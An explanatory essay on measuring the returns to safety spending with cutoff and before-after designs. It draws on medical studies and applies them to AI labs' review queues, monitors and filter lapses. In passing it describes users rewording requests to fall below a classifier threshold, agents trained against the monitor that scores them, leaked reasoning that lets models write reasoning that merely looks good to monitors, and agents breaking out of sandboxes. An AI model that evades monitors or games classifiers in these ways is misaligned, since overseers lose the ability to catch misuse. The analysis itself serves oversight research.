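Y is the outcome and X is the input. Subscript 1 marks the side of the cutoff that gets more of the input, and 0 the other side. Researchers usually fit a line to the cases on each side and use the lines to estimate Y and X at the cutoff, so that the ordinary effect of weight on survival doesn't distort the result. Here, spending $4,000 more per baby prevented about one death per 100 babies, or $400,000 per life saved. The published estimate is $550,000 in 2006 dollars, which implies a smaller mortality difference of about 0.7 percentage points.

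This calculation assumes that the label affects survival only through care that appears in the hospital's costs. If nurses also watch labeled babies more closely at no recorded cost, the calculation would overstate how many lives the spending itself saves.

### The trouble with round numbers

The most serious objection is that many hospitals round babies' weights. *Running and Jumping Variables in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, a working paper by the economist Waddell and others, found that hospitals weigh the children of white and highly educated mothers most precisely, so less healthy babies are more common at round numbers. A baby recorded at exactly 1,500 grams doesn't qualify as very low birth weight, so it falls in the group that gets less care.

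This can create a false effect. Suppose the extra care does nothing, and 5 percent of babies die on both sides of the cutoff. Now suppose a fifth of the babies in the heavier group are instead from poorer families, were recorded by their hospitals at exactly 1,500 grams, and die at a rate of 9 percent. The death rate in the heavier group rises to 5.8 percent, and the care seems to have prevented 0.8 deaths per 100 babies.

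The working paper found that being just below any multiple of 100 grams looks "good", even though doctors have no special rule at most of them. It concluded that the true effect at 1,500 grams appeared to be zero. *Saving Babies?* (Barreca, Guldi and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the criticism, was milder. It showed that the estimates change a great deal when researchers drop births very close to 1,500 grams, which weakens confidence in the original result.

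Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, replied that the estimated returns fall without the disputed births but remain large. They found the benefit concentrated in lower-quality hospitals, where the estimate is about the same with or without them. Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson (2013), in *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement*, found lower mortality and higher school test scores among children in Chile and Norway who received extra care because of the same cutoff. Rounding could explain these results only if it produced a similar bias in both countries.

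The extra care probably saves lives, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Even if the effect were only a fifth of the original estimate, each life saved would cost about $2.8 million, well below the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life.

A cutoff study can go wrong even when nobody manipulates anything. In *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, Barreca, Lindo and Waddell (2012) simulated the rounding problem and found that the usual checks are poor at detecting it. The bias can change direction depending on where the round numbers lie and how wide a band around the cutoff researchers include.

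### Which ambulance arrives

Chance can also assign people to groups without any cutoff. In many American cities, several ambulance companies serve the same streets, and each tends to favor certain hospitals. In the area around Bellevue Hospital in New York City, fire department ambulances took 61 percent of their patients to Bellevue, while private ambulances took 25 percent of theirs. Two neighbors with the same illness could end up in different hospitals depending on which ambulance was free.

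*Measuring Returns to Hospital Care* (Doyle, Graves and colleagues, 2015) used chance assignment to test whether hospitals that receive more money from Medicare save more lives. The study covered 351,701 patients who arrived by ambulance with one of 29 conditions, such as a heart attack or a broken hip. Patients who can choose when to seek care tend to come in on weekdays, so to exclude them, the study used only conditions for which about two sevenths of admissions fall on a weekend.

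For each patient, the researchers calculated how much Medicare spent on hospital care for the other patients the same ambulance company carried. They compared patients in the same zip code. If a company's other patients cost 10 percent more, the patient typically went to a hospital that was 1.7 percent more expensive. This difference is small, but there were enough patients to measure an effect.

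The design works only if the ambulance companies carry similar patients. Doyle and colleagues checked this by predicting each patient's risk of death from age, illness and other recorded details. The predicted rate was 33.3 percent both for companies that favored the cheapest hospitals and for those that favored the most expensive. The actual rates were 38.0 percent for the first group and 36.2 percent for the second.

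After full adjustment, 10 percent more hospital spending (about $800) lowered the death rate within a year by 1.9 percentage points. It also raised Medicare's total spending on the patient that year by about $1,500. Using the formula from the newborn study, the cost is 1,500/0.019, or about $80,000 for each additional patient who survived at least a year. Statistical uncertainty in the mortality effect alone gives a range of about $50,000 to $195,000.

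The researchers repeated the test in New York State with people who lived near the border between two ambulance territories. For each 10 percent of extra spending, mortality fell by about 5 percent in the national data but only about 2 percent in New York. The researchers report that the two results agree, because a hospital one standard deviation more expensive than average had 10 percent lower mortality nationally and 9 percent lower mortality in New York. But hospital costs varied about twice as much in the New York data, and marginal returns depend on the effect per dollar, so the results agree less well than that comparison suggests.

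The ambulance determines which hospital a patient goes to, and so everything else about the hospital, including how good its surgeons are. The $80,000 is therefore the price of moving a patient to a more expensive hospital. Giving a cheap hospital 10 percent more money might achieve less, and Doyle and colleagues acknowledge that expensive hospitals might be able to save as many lives with less money. The result applies only to emergency patients whose destination depended on the ambulance. The researchers found almost no benefit for the deadliest quarter of diagnoses, mostly severe infections of the blood.

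### Why regional comparisons missed these returns

Part of the difference comes from illness missing from the records, which can make useful care look useless. When Doyle and colleagues compared the same patients in the ordinary way, adjusting for recorded illness but ignoring the ambulance company, 10 percent more spending was associated with a death rate only 0.2 percentage points lower. That is about a tenth of the effect they found when they used the ambulance company to compare patients.

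Doyle had earlier found something similar in Florida. Residents and local medicine influence each other over the years, so Doyle studied tourists, who had no influence on how local doctors practiced. Among tourists who visited similar destinations, those who fell ill in high-spending areas were substantially more likely to survive.

The studies also measure different things. The newborn and ambulance studies cover only critical moments, while the Dartmouth rankings reflect much more than emergency treatment. A region could save lives in its emergency rooms but waste money on repeated scans and specialist visits, and its average survival might look no better than elsewhere.

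Their results refute the idea that extra spending achieves nothing in an emergency, but they don't show that medicine as a whole is far from the flat of the curve. An earlier version of the ambulance study, *Do High-Cost Hospitals Deliver Better Care?* (Doyle, Graves and colleagues, 2012), also found signs of diminishing returns to hospital spending.

### When doctors differ in skill

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studied radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Because the hospitals assigned patients to radiologists almost at random, each radiologist should have seen about the same share of patients with pneumonia, but some diagnosed it much more often than others.

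Radiologists who diagnosed more cases of pneumonia also missed more. A case counted as missed when a patient whom the radiologist had cleared turned out to have pneumonia soon afterwards. If radiologists differed only in how cautious they were, those who diagnosed more cases would have missed fewer. Those who diagnosed more were less skilled, and a radiologist who can't read an X-ray well has good reason to diagnose pneumonia when in doubt, because missing it is worse than a false alarm.

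Differences in skill accounted for 39 percent of the variation in radiologists' diagnoses. A study that attributed all the variation to differences in caution would have concluded that diagnosing more patients causes more missed cases. Training the weaker radiologists is the better remedy, because the researchers found that improving skill would do more good than making every radiologist follow the same guideline.

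### A cutoff for human review

No AI lab appears to have published a study that uses a cutoff or chance assignment to estimate the return on its safety work. The easiest place to start is probably human review. Labs use classifiers, programs that score each conversation or agent action for signs of misuse, and send the highest-scoring cases to human reviewers. Cases just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, except that reviewers look at most of those above it.

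Suppose a lab sends accounts that score 0.80 or more to human review. Over three months, 20,000 accounts score between 0.78 and 0.80, and another 20,000 between 0.80 and 0.82. Reviewers also see some accounts below the cutoff because of complaints, and never reach some above it because of a backlog. The lab then checks how many of the accounts have users who misuse its model in the following 30 days.

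| Score | Accounts that people review | Accounts with confirmed misuse in the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 10 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Just below 0.80 | 10 percent | 6.0 percent |
| 0.80 | 90 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 0.82 | 90 percent | 5.4 percent |

At the cutoff, misuse drops by 1.5 percentage points while the share of accounts that people review rises by 80 points. Each review lowers the chance of later misuse by 1.5/80, or about 1.9 percentage points, so the lab stops one misusing account for every 53 reviews. If a review takes ten minutes and costs $8, stopping one misusing account costs about $430. Comparing the average misuse in each band would have shown a drop of only 0.55 points, because accounts with higher scores are riskier.

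With these numbers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the cost runs from about $270 to $1,020. The lab could narrow the interval by collecting data for longer or by including a wider range of scores, but a wider range would make the result depend more on whether straight lines fit the data well.

The result shows what the lab would gain by reviewing slightly more accounts, since the next ones in line score just below 0.80. If a study large enough to detect a useful drop in misuse at the cutoff found none, human review would be on the flat of the curve at that score. Reviews of accounts that score 0.99 might still be very valuable.

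The main assumption is that nothing else relevant changes at 0.80. It fails if crossing that cutoff also slows down the account or triggers an automatic warning, because the lab would then credit the reviewers with the effect of these automatic measures. Giving each safeguard its own cutoff would solve this.

Users who notice that certain wording leads to a ban may also reword their requests until the score falls just below 0.80. Determined abusers would then be more common just below the cutoff than just above it, which would make review look more effective than it is. An unusually large number of accounts just below the cutoff would be a warning sign. Keeping the cutoff secret helps, as does using each account's first score, before its owner has had a chance to learn.

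An AI agent trained against the monitor that scores its actions could produce the same pattern, so the lab should run the study with a monitor that was not used in training.

Rounding is a risk here too. A language model that rates conversations from 0 to 100 may give many of them exactly 80, much as hospitals record many babies' weights as exactly 1,500 grams. The lab can repeat the analysis without the conversations rated exactly 80 and look for false effects at 70 and 90, where no rule changes.

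Measuring the outcome takes the most care, because reviewers who keep watching the accounts they have examined will introduce detection bias. Other staff should check a random sample of accounts from both sides of the cutoff over the same 30 days, without knowing the accounts' scores or whether anyone reviewed them. They should also link new accounts to banned users, so that a fraudster who returns under another name isn't counted as a success.

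The calculation should also include wrongful bans. If reviewers ban 4 percent of the accounts they see near the cutoff but prevent misuse by only 1.9 percent of those accounts, more than half of the bans prevent no confirmed misuse that month, and some of those banned users are probably honest.

Only the lab has the scores, the review logs and the later activity of each account, though it can't easily see whether a banned user has moved to a competitor. Outsiders could supply part of the outcome data, such as fraud that banks trace to a particular service. The lab could publish the results without revealing the cutoff by reporting each score as its distance from the cutoff.

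Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents has an even simpler cutoff, because people review only the 50 or so top-priority transcripts of finished work each week. The transcript ranked 50th should be much like the one ranked 51st. If the company compared the last five transcripts that people review each week with the next five in the ranking, it would have 260 on each side of the cutoff after a year.

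Because the work is already finished, review can only prevent a repeat. The study could measure whether the same kind of problem recurs in the same team's agents within a month. If it recurs in 20 percent of unreviewed cases and review halves that rate, the study would need about 200 independent cases in each group for adequate statistical power. It would require little work beyond checking ten old cases a week for recurrence.

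### Strict and lenient reviewers

A lab that gives each case to whichever reviewer is free can run its own version of the ambulance study, because some reviewers ban more users than others and users are assigned to them by chance. The lab would measure each reviewer's strictness by how often they ban users in other cases, then compare later misuse by users assigned to strict reviewers with later misuse by users assigned to lenient ones.

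Suppose strict reviewers ban 12 percent of the accounts they review and lenient reviewers ban 8 percent. Later, 4 percent of the strict reviewers' accounts misuse the model, compared with 5 percent of the lenient reviewers'. For every four extra bans, one prevents an account from misusing the model and three are needless. If each misuse does $500 of damage and each needless ban costs a user $50, 100 extra bans prevent $12,500 of damage and cost users $3,750, so the lab should become stricter.

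This is the return on strictness, which costs the lab almost nothing. To estimate the return on money, the lab could compare reviewers who work at different speeds. If the slower reviewers spend four more minutes on a case, at a cost of $3.20, and later misuse is 0.4 percentage points lower, each additional account they stop costs $800. In the earlier example, the lab could stop one for about $430 by lowering the cutoff, so it would do better to review more accounts than to review the same ones more slowly.

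The study of radiologists shows how such comparisons can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 accounts, 10 of which belong to abusers. The more skilled reviewer bans 12 accounts, including 9 of the abusers'. The less skilled reviewer bans 20 but catches 7 abusers. The reviewer who bans more accounts therefore misses three abusers instead of one, so a naive comparison implies that banning more accounts causes more misuse.

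If chance assigns the cases and reviewers differ only in strictness, 10 extra bans should stop misuse by between 0 and 10 accounts. A result further outside that range than chance would explain suggests that reviewers also differ in skill. A result inside the range doesn't rule that out, so the lab should also have every reviewer judge the same set of cases, whose correct answers it knows. The lab should take the same precaution when it compares fast and slow reviewers, since the slow ones may be more experienced or more conscientious.

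Assignment is often less random than it looks. A lab may send cases in Portuguese to people who read Portuguese, pass the hardest ones to senior staff or let reviewers skip cases. The night shift may see different users from the day shift. The lab should compare only reviewers who draw from the same queue in the same hour, as Doyle and colleagues compared only patients in the same zip code. It should also check that the cases strict and lenient reviewers receive have similar classifier scores and account ages before review.

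The records must show who first received each case, even if someone else finished it. They must also include the time of assignment, the decision, the minutes spent and what the account did afterwards. Only the lab could assemble all of this, although a contractor that employs the reviewers may hold some of it. The number of reviewers matters as much as the number of cases. With six reviewers, one who is unusually good could determine the result, even if they saw many thousands of accounts.

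### Legal and internal thresholds

Laws create cutoffs too, and outsiders can see them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. In principle, a researcher could compare how easily testers break the safeguards of models just above and just below these cutoffs.

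The comparison assumes that models on either side of the threshold differ only in their legal duties. But developers choose how much computing power to use, and one who wants to avoid the rules can stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That developer may also care less about safety than one who crosses the threshold, and the law would then seem to work even if it had no effect on safety. A cluster of models just below the threshold would be evidence that developers are avoiding the rules. A researcher could reduce the problem by classifying models by the amount of training developers had planned before they knew about the rule, but only the developers have those plans.

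Too few models lie near either threshold for a study to reliably detect a modest effect. With ten models on each side, the share that pass a safety test would have to rise from about 20 to 75 percent for the study to have a good chance of detecting the change. Researchers could include models further from the threshold, but a model trained with ten times as much computing power is likely to be more capable and to come from a richer company.

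Compute thresholds are also less sharp than birth-weight cutoffs. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. A company with one model above the threshold may apply the same safeguards to all its products. Outsiders often have to estimate training compute, and an estimate that is off by a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Regulators could help by collecting exact compute figures and the amount each developer spent on safety because of the law. Without the spending figures, researchers could show that the law worked but could not calculate the return per dollar.

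Even a perfect study at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would mainly measure what happens when a smaller developer first has to do serious safety work, where returns are probably much higher. It would provide little evidence about the last dollar at the largest labs, whose newest models are far above that threshold.

Labs' own capability thresholds are more relevant to the question. Several labs promise stronger safeguards once a model can, for example, give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. But a lab bases that judgment on many tests and expert opinions, so there may be no single score for comparing models. It can also influence the result by testing more or less thoroughly, or adopt the safeguards early as a precaution. Each lab also releases only a few major models a year, of which perhaps one or two would be near its threshold.

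Internal rules that apply to accounts would be much more useful. If a lab checks the identity of every customer who spends more than $1,000 a month, it could compare later misuse among thousands of customers just above and below that amount. Fraudsters who know the rule would stay below $1,000, so the lab should look for a cluster there and group customers by their spending before it announced the rule. It could then divide the drop in misuse by the cost of the extra checks.

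## Lapses, cutbacks and sudden expansions of safety work

When a filter fails, a team closes, or monitoring expands to agents it did not cover before, a researcher can compare harm at the lab before and after the change. Because the lab is compared with its own past, lasting differences between labs, such as wealth or country, don't distort the result. But harm also changes for reasons unrelated to safety work, and the researcher can estimate by how much from a second lab whose safety work stayed the same.

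Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose lab A has 8 incidents per million agent-hours, expands its monitoring and then has 4. Over the same period lab B, which left its safety work alone, goes from 7 to 6. The estimated effect is

(4 − 8) − (6 − 7) = −3,

or 3 fewer incidents per million agent-hours. A's own record shows a fall of 4, but B's suggests that one of the 4 would have disappeared anyway, perhaps because models everywhere became more reliable. If A's agents worked 20 million hours in the later period and the expansion cost $6 million, it prevented 60 incidents at $100,000 each.

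The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the expansion, A's rate would have fallen by as much as B's did. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the expansion, but a researcher can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months. The estimate also depends on whether "as much" means the same number or the same proportion. Here the choice makes little difference, because assuming that A's rate would also have fallen by one seventh changes the estimate only from 3 to 2.9. But if B's rate had fallen from 70 to 60, subtracting 10 from A's earlier rate would predict −2 incidents, so only proportions would make sense.

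Each of the four rates has its own random error, so the method needs a lot of data. To detect a difference of 3 with 80 percent power, each lab would need about 22 million agent-hours before the change and as many after it. More hours would not correct for one-off events, such as A replacing its model in the same month. Researchers deal with those by studying many groups, which is easier with American states than with AI labs.

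### Medicaid and mortality

Medicaid is the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Congress intended the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to extend it to nearly all adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty line, but in 2012 the Supreme Court let each state decide. About half the states expanded the program in 2014, some did so later, and the rest have not.

Sommers, Baicker and Epstein (2012) had already compared three states that expanded Medicaid in the early 2000s with neighboring states that did not. Adult mortality fell by about 6 percent relative to the neighboring states, but the result depended heavily on New York. The 2014 expansion included many more states, but most residents of any state gained no coverage, and their deaths added noise to the mortality comparison. Black, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2022) used simulations to show that researchers could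 not reliably detect an effect of plausible size in data on whole state populations.

*Medicaid and Mortality* (Miller, Johnson and Wherry, 2021) therefore linked survey answers to death records and looked only at people aged 55 to 64 who were likely to qualify for Medicaid. Before 2014, death rates had moved together in the states that expanded Medicaid and those that did not. Afterwards, annual mortality fell by 0.13 percentage points more in the states that expanded, a reduction of about 9 percent.

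Wyse and Meyer (2025), in *Saved by Medicaid*, linked the 2010 census to tax records to follow 37 million low-income adults, including younger ones. They committed to an analysis plan in advance, which is rare in such studies and stops researchers from picking the method that gives the most striking answer. Medicaid expansion raised enrollment by 12 percentage points and lowered mortality in the whole group by 2.5 percent. If all the benefit went to new enrollees, their risk of death fell by 2.5/0.12, or about 21 percent.

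The expansions cost $5.4 million for each life saved, about half the value US agencies place on a life. So insuring more poor adults was not on the flat of the curve, where more spending does little for health, even if some of the extra care for people already insured was.

The same dilution would occur at a lab. If a lab extends monitoring to another 12 percent of its agents and incidents among them fall by 21 percent, the lab's total number of incidents falls by only 2.5 percent (assuming these agents were as prone to incidents as the rest). A study of the newly covered agents might find an effect that a study of the total would probably miss.

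### Why incidents fall after a bad month

The main threat to any study of expansions in safety work is that labs often expand it because something has gone wrong. Studies of Medicaid expansion did not face this problem, because states were not responding to an unusually deadly year.

Say a lab averages 6 incidents a month and its safety never changes. By chance, about one month in twelve will have 10 or more incidents, and those months will average almost 11. If the lab expands its safety work after each of them, incidents will drop by about 45 percent the next month, on average, even if the expansion is useless. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

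A comparison lab does not solve the problem, because it did not have the same bad luck. In the example of labs A and B, suppose A's normal rate was 5 and the 8 was due to bad luck. A's rate would have returned to 5 without the expansion, and the general decline seen at B would have lowered it to 4. The expansion would have had no effect, yet the method would give an estimated reduction of 3.

In a well-documented case from medicine, a program in Camden, New Jersey, sent nurses and social workers to help patients who were constantly in and out of the hospital. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein et al., 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the program or to ordinary care. Between the six months before enrollment and the six months after, hospital admissions fell by 38 percentage points in the program group and by about as much in the other group. The patients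 had joined the study at their worst moment, and most would have improved without the program.

A researcher without random assignment can compare what followed the lab's bad month with what followed equally bad months after which the lab changed nothing. The researcher can also leave out the months that prompted the expansion and use the average of the year before them as the starting point. If A's rate averaged 5 over that year, the apparent effect disappears. Neither method works well when the bad month reflects a real change, such as a new model that behaves worse, because the older months are then a poor guide to what would have happened without the expansion.

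It is better to study changes that have nothing to do with recent incidents. Accidents are one source of them.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed an accident that looks almost like an experiment. The company uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where people talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and kept the traffic out of every review system.

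Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

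Finding no misuse among 50,000 people limits how common it could have been. If a share p of them had misused the models, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)^50,000. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000, so with 95 percent confidence the true share was no higher. This is the rule of three, which also applies to catastrophes that have never happened. The calculation uses people rather than exchanges because each person accounts for some 2,700 exchanges, and someone who behaves well in the first will usually behave well in the rest. Dividing 3 by all 133 million exchanges would give a much lower limit, about 2 in 100 million, which the data don't support.

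Anthropic ran without its filter for most of a year, and apparently nothing happened. These data are not enough to conclude that the classifiers are on the flat of the curve, where more spending brings little benefit.

The review was more likely to miss an attacker than the figures suggest. According to a footnote in the report, cited by The Next Web, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's requests would have looked like other red-teaming work, most of which staff did not read. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 flagged, finding nothing in them is consistent with as many as 34 bad ones among the 378. If those 34 came from different people, the rate would be 68 in 100,000, more than ten times the limit above.

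Sonnet 5 will also have failed to flag some dangerous conversations. If it caught half of all misusers, the limit doubles to 12 in 100,000, and if it caught a tenth, the limit is 60 in 100,000. When Anthropic searched for tests in which its models had unintended internet access, the first review similarly missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a further incident.

The contractors were not typical users either. They worked for companies that knew who they were and paid them, and they presumably expected someone to read what they wrote. Screening was still weak, and many vendors could not have stopped even what the report calls "CB-1 threat actors", apparently the individuals and small groups with limited resources in Anthropic's first weapons scenario. Some contractors did break other rules, using a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. Serious attempts do occur among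 ordinary users. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons.

Deterrence makes the lapse still harder to interpret. Anthropic had said publicly that its models had these classifiers, and the contractors had no way of knowing that theirs were off. Some may therefore never have tried anything they expected the classifiers to block. This makes the lapse weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic announced that it was abandoning the classifiers.

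At a rate of 6 in 100,000, a service with 10 million users would have 600 people looking for help with a biological weapon. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By that estimate, lowering the annual chance by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but a review of 50,000 people could not detect such a small change.

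Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That judgment is reasonable, but outsiders have not tested it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different part of the report and is based only on the report's text. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the whole report, but had not done so when the report came out.

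The lapse is more useful for assessing the company's own risk ratings as a possible outcome measure. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" while the filters were off for 50,000 people. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms when it made that rating, and it now rates the February risk as low rather than very low. A researcher who used these ratings to measure the effect of safety work would have seen no change when the lapse began.

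### A lapse that varied from model to model

The August report also describes a lapse that is more useful for research because its size differed between models. When Anthropic trains a model by rewarding good work, it tries to hide the model's written reasoning from the programs that assign the rewards. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic found that the reasoning had reached those programs anyway.

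| Model | Share of training episodes with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4 percent |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1 percent |

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes that the leak made it substantially harder for monitors to catch bad behavior from Mythos Preview's reasoning. Mythos Preview had the largest leak, which is consistent with that view. But it was also a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, and stronger models may be harder to monitor for other reasons. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by comparing tasks within a single model. If the leaks affected programming tasks but not, say, mathematics, and monitoring became less effective only on programming, the leak would be the likely cause. Anthropic has repeatedly found new sources of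 leakage after thinking it had removed nearly all of them, so it should treat the percentages as minimums.

### What followed the cuts at Twitter

No AI lab has made a cut as large and public as the one at Twitter, now called X. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its employees within days. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later obtained figures showing that the number of staff and contractors who dealt with abuse and other harmful content had fallen by about 30 percent worldwide by May 2023. The number of engineers in this work fell by 80 percent, from 279 to 55, while the number of contract moderators fell by 12 percent. Response times to reports of hateful content rose by 20 percent for tweets and 75 percent for direct messages.

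*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) measured hate speech in English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate was about 50 percent higher after Musk bought the platform than in the months before, and it stayed high until at least May 2023. The number of likes on hateful posts doubled. Activity by fake accounts did not fall, despite Musk's promise to defeat them.

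The researchers warn against attributing the 50 percent increase in hate speech to any particular policy. The increase began shortly before the purchase, and so before the layoffs. Musk also restored many banned accounts, changed the rules and attracted people who expected to say what they liked, any of which could have raised hate speech even with a full staff of moderators. Dividing the increase by the 30 percent staff cut gives a rise of about 1.7 percent for every 1 percent of staff removed, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the layoffs' effect.

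Another platform would be an imperfect comparison for Twitter. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, and some users moved between platforms because of what happened at Twitter. A comparison within Twitter would be stronger. If Twitter had dismissed most of its Portuguese-speaking moderators but kept those who read Japanese, a researcher could subtract the change in hateful Japanese posts from the change in Portuguese ones. This would help separate the effect of the dismissals from the effects of new rules and a new owner, which would have reached both languages. The cuts did vary by region, reaching about 45 percent in the Asia-Pacific, but only X knows which languages and tasks lost people.

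### Closing a safety team

OpenAI has closed several safety teams. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, less than a year after announcing it. That October it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for such AI. In February 2026 the news site Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team of six or seven people.

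These closures are a poor basis for estimating the returns to safety spending. Closing a team does not necessarily cut spending. OpenAI moved some of the people to other teams where they could continue similar work. To measure the change in resources, a researcher would need to know each person's assignments and each project's compute before and after the closure. The effect on outcomes is even harder to measure because the Superalignment team was working on models that did not exist yet. Incidents in the next few quarters would look the same whether its research was essential or worthless.

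People who leave one lab also tend to join another. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic the same month. Suppose OpenAI lost ten safety researchers and Anthropic hired all ten. The difference between the two labs' safety headcounts would change by 20, while the industry's total stayed the same. If each researcher's work prevented one incident a year at the lab that employed them, a difference-in-differences estimate with Anthropic as the comparison would show the closure causing 20 extra incidents a year at OpenAI, when it had actually caused 10.

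### When monitoring expands

Expansions of monitoring should be easier to study because their effects come sooner. The evaluation group METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that when outside testers arrived, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI has since said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

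OpenAI could compare these runs with those of its weaker models, if it left the monitoring of the weaker models unchanged. In a hypothetical example, agents broke out of their permitted environment in 40 of every 10,000 runs of the strong models before the change and 20 after it, while breakouts by the weaker models fell from 15 to 12. If both groups would have fallen by the same number without the monitoring, the estimated effect is 17 fewer breakouts per 10,000 runs. If they would have fallen by the same proportion, the strong models would have dropped to 32 anyway, and the estimated effect is 12. That difference is large enough to change a budget decision, and only a longer record from before the change could show which assumption fits better.

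Monitoring raises the number of incidents a lab notices, so the "before" figure cannot come from OpenAI's incident list. The company would have to run the same detector on stored records from before and after monitoring began. If it did not keep full records of the unmonitored runs, nobody can reconstruct the "before" figure.

Anthropic is in a better position to run such a study. According to Mowshowitz, its internal monitoring was uneven before the summer's incidents. One monitor read all the output from the most common agent tools, and another examined a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. The company sampled only 0.2 percent of the other traffic that showed signs of tool use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated August 31, 2026, reports that the company has extended monitoring to most other forms of internal work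 by its strongest agents.

The newly covered agents could therefore serve as the treatment group, and agents in the common coding tools, whose coverage did not change, as the comparison group. Regression to the mean is less of a worry here than usual, because the incidents that prompted the expansion took place in outside companies' test environments, and problems in the newly covered internal work were not necessarily more common than usual at the time. Anthropic logs most of the traffic that it does not monitor, so it could score the old and new transcripts in the same way and see whether a type of problem that reviewers flagged in September had become rarer among the newly covered agents by December. The two groups share the same models, employees and release dates, which no two labs do.

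A comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI over the same months would be much weaker. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, noted that the company began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's disclosure thus changed Anthropic's safety work almost at once. If both labs halved their incidents as a result, difference-in-differences would show little or no effect, even though the extra work had succeeded at both.

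### A delay that no incident prompted

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had led to the decision. If that is right, regression to the mean would not bias an estimate of the delay's effect, as it would for most other expansions.

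The obvious measure of the delay's benefit is time gained, which is small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. This figure comes from a forecasting model, and nobody has observed the postponement. It is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, as did its competitors' work. Similarly, in Gan's model, a lab that halves its capability research takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get through the takeoff period, because its compute keeps growing in the meantime.

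Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capability research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Each of the first 14 days of waiting therefore adds about 2.6 days of delay and each of the next 46 adds about 1.9, so returns diminish but stay well above zero. The wait recurs with every new model, which presumably helps explain why a 14-day wait achieves more than a single six-week delay.

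Two or three days is a poor measure of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. If six weeks of work made the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing else. Lifland's group doubts gains of this size are enough, because it believes making the risk very small would require many years of slower development.

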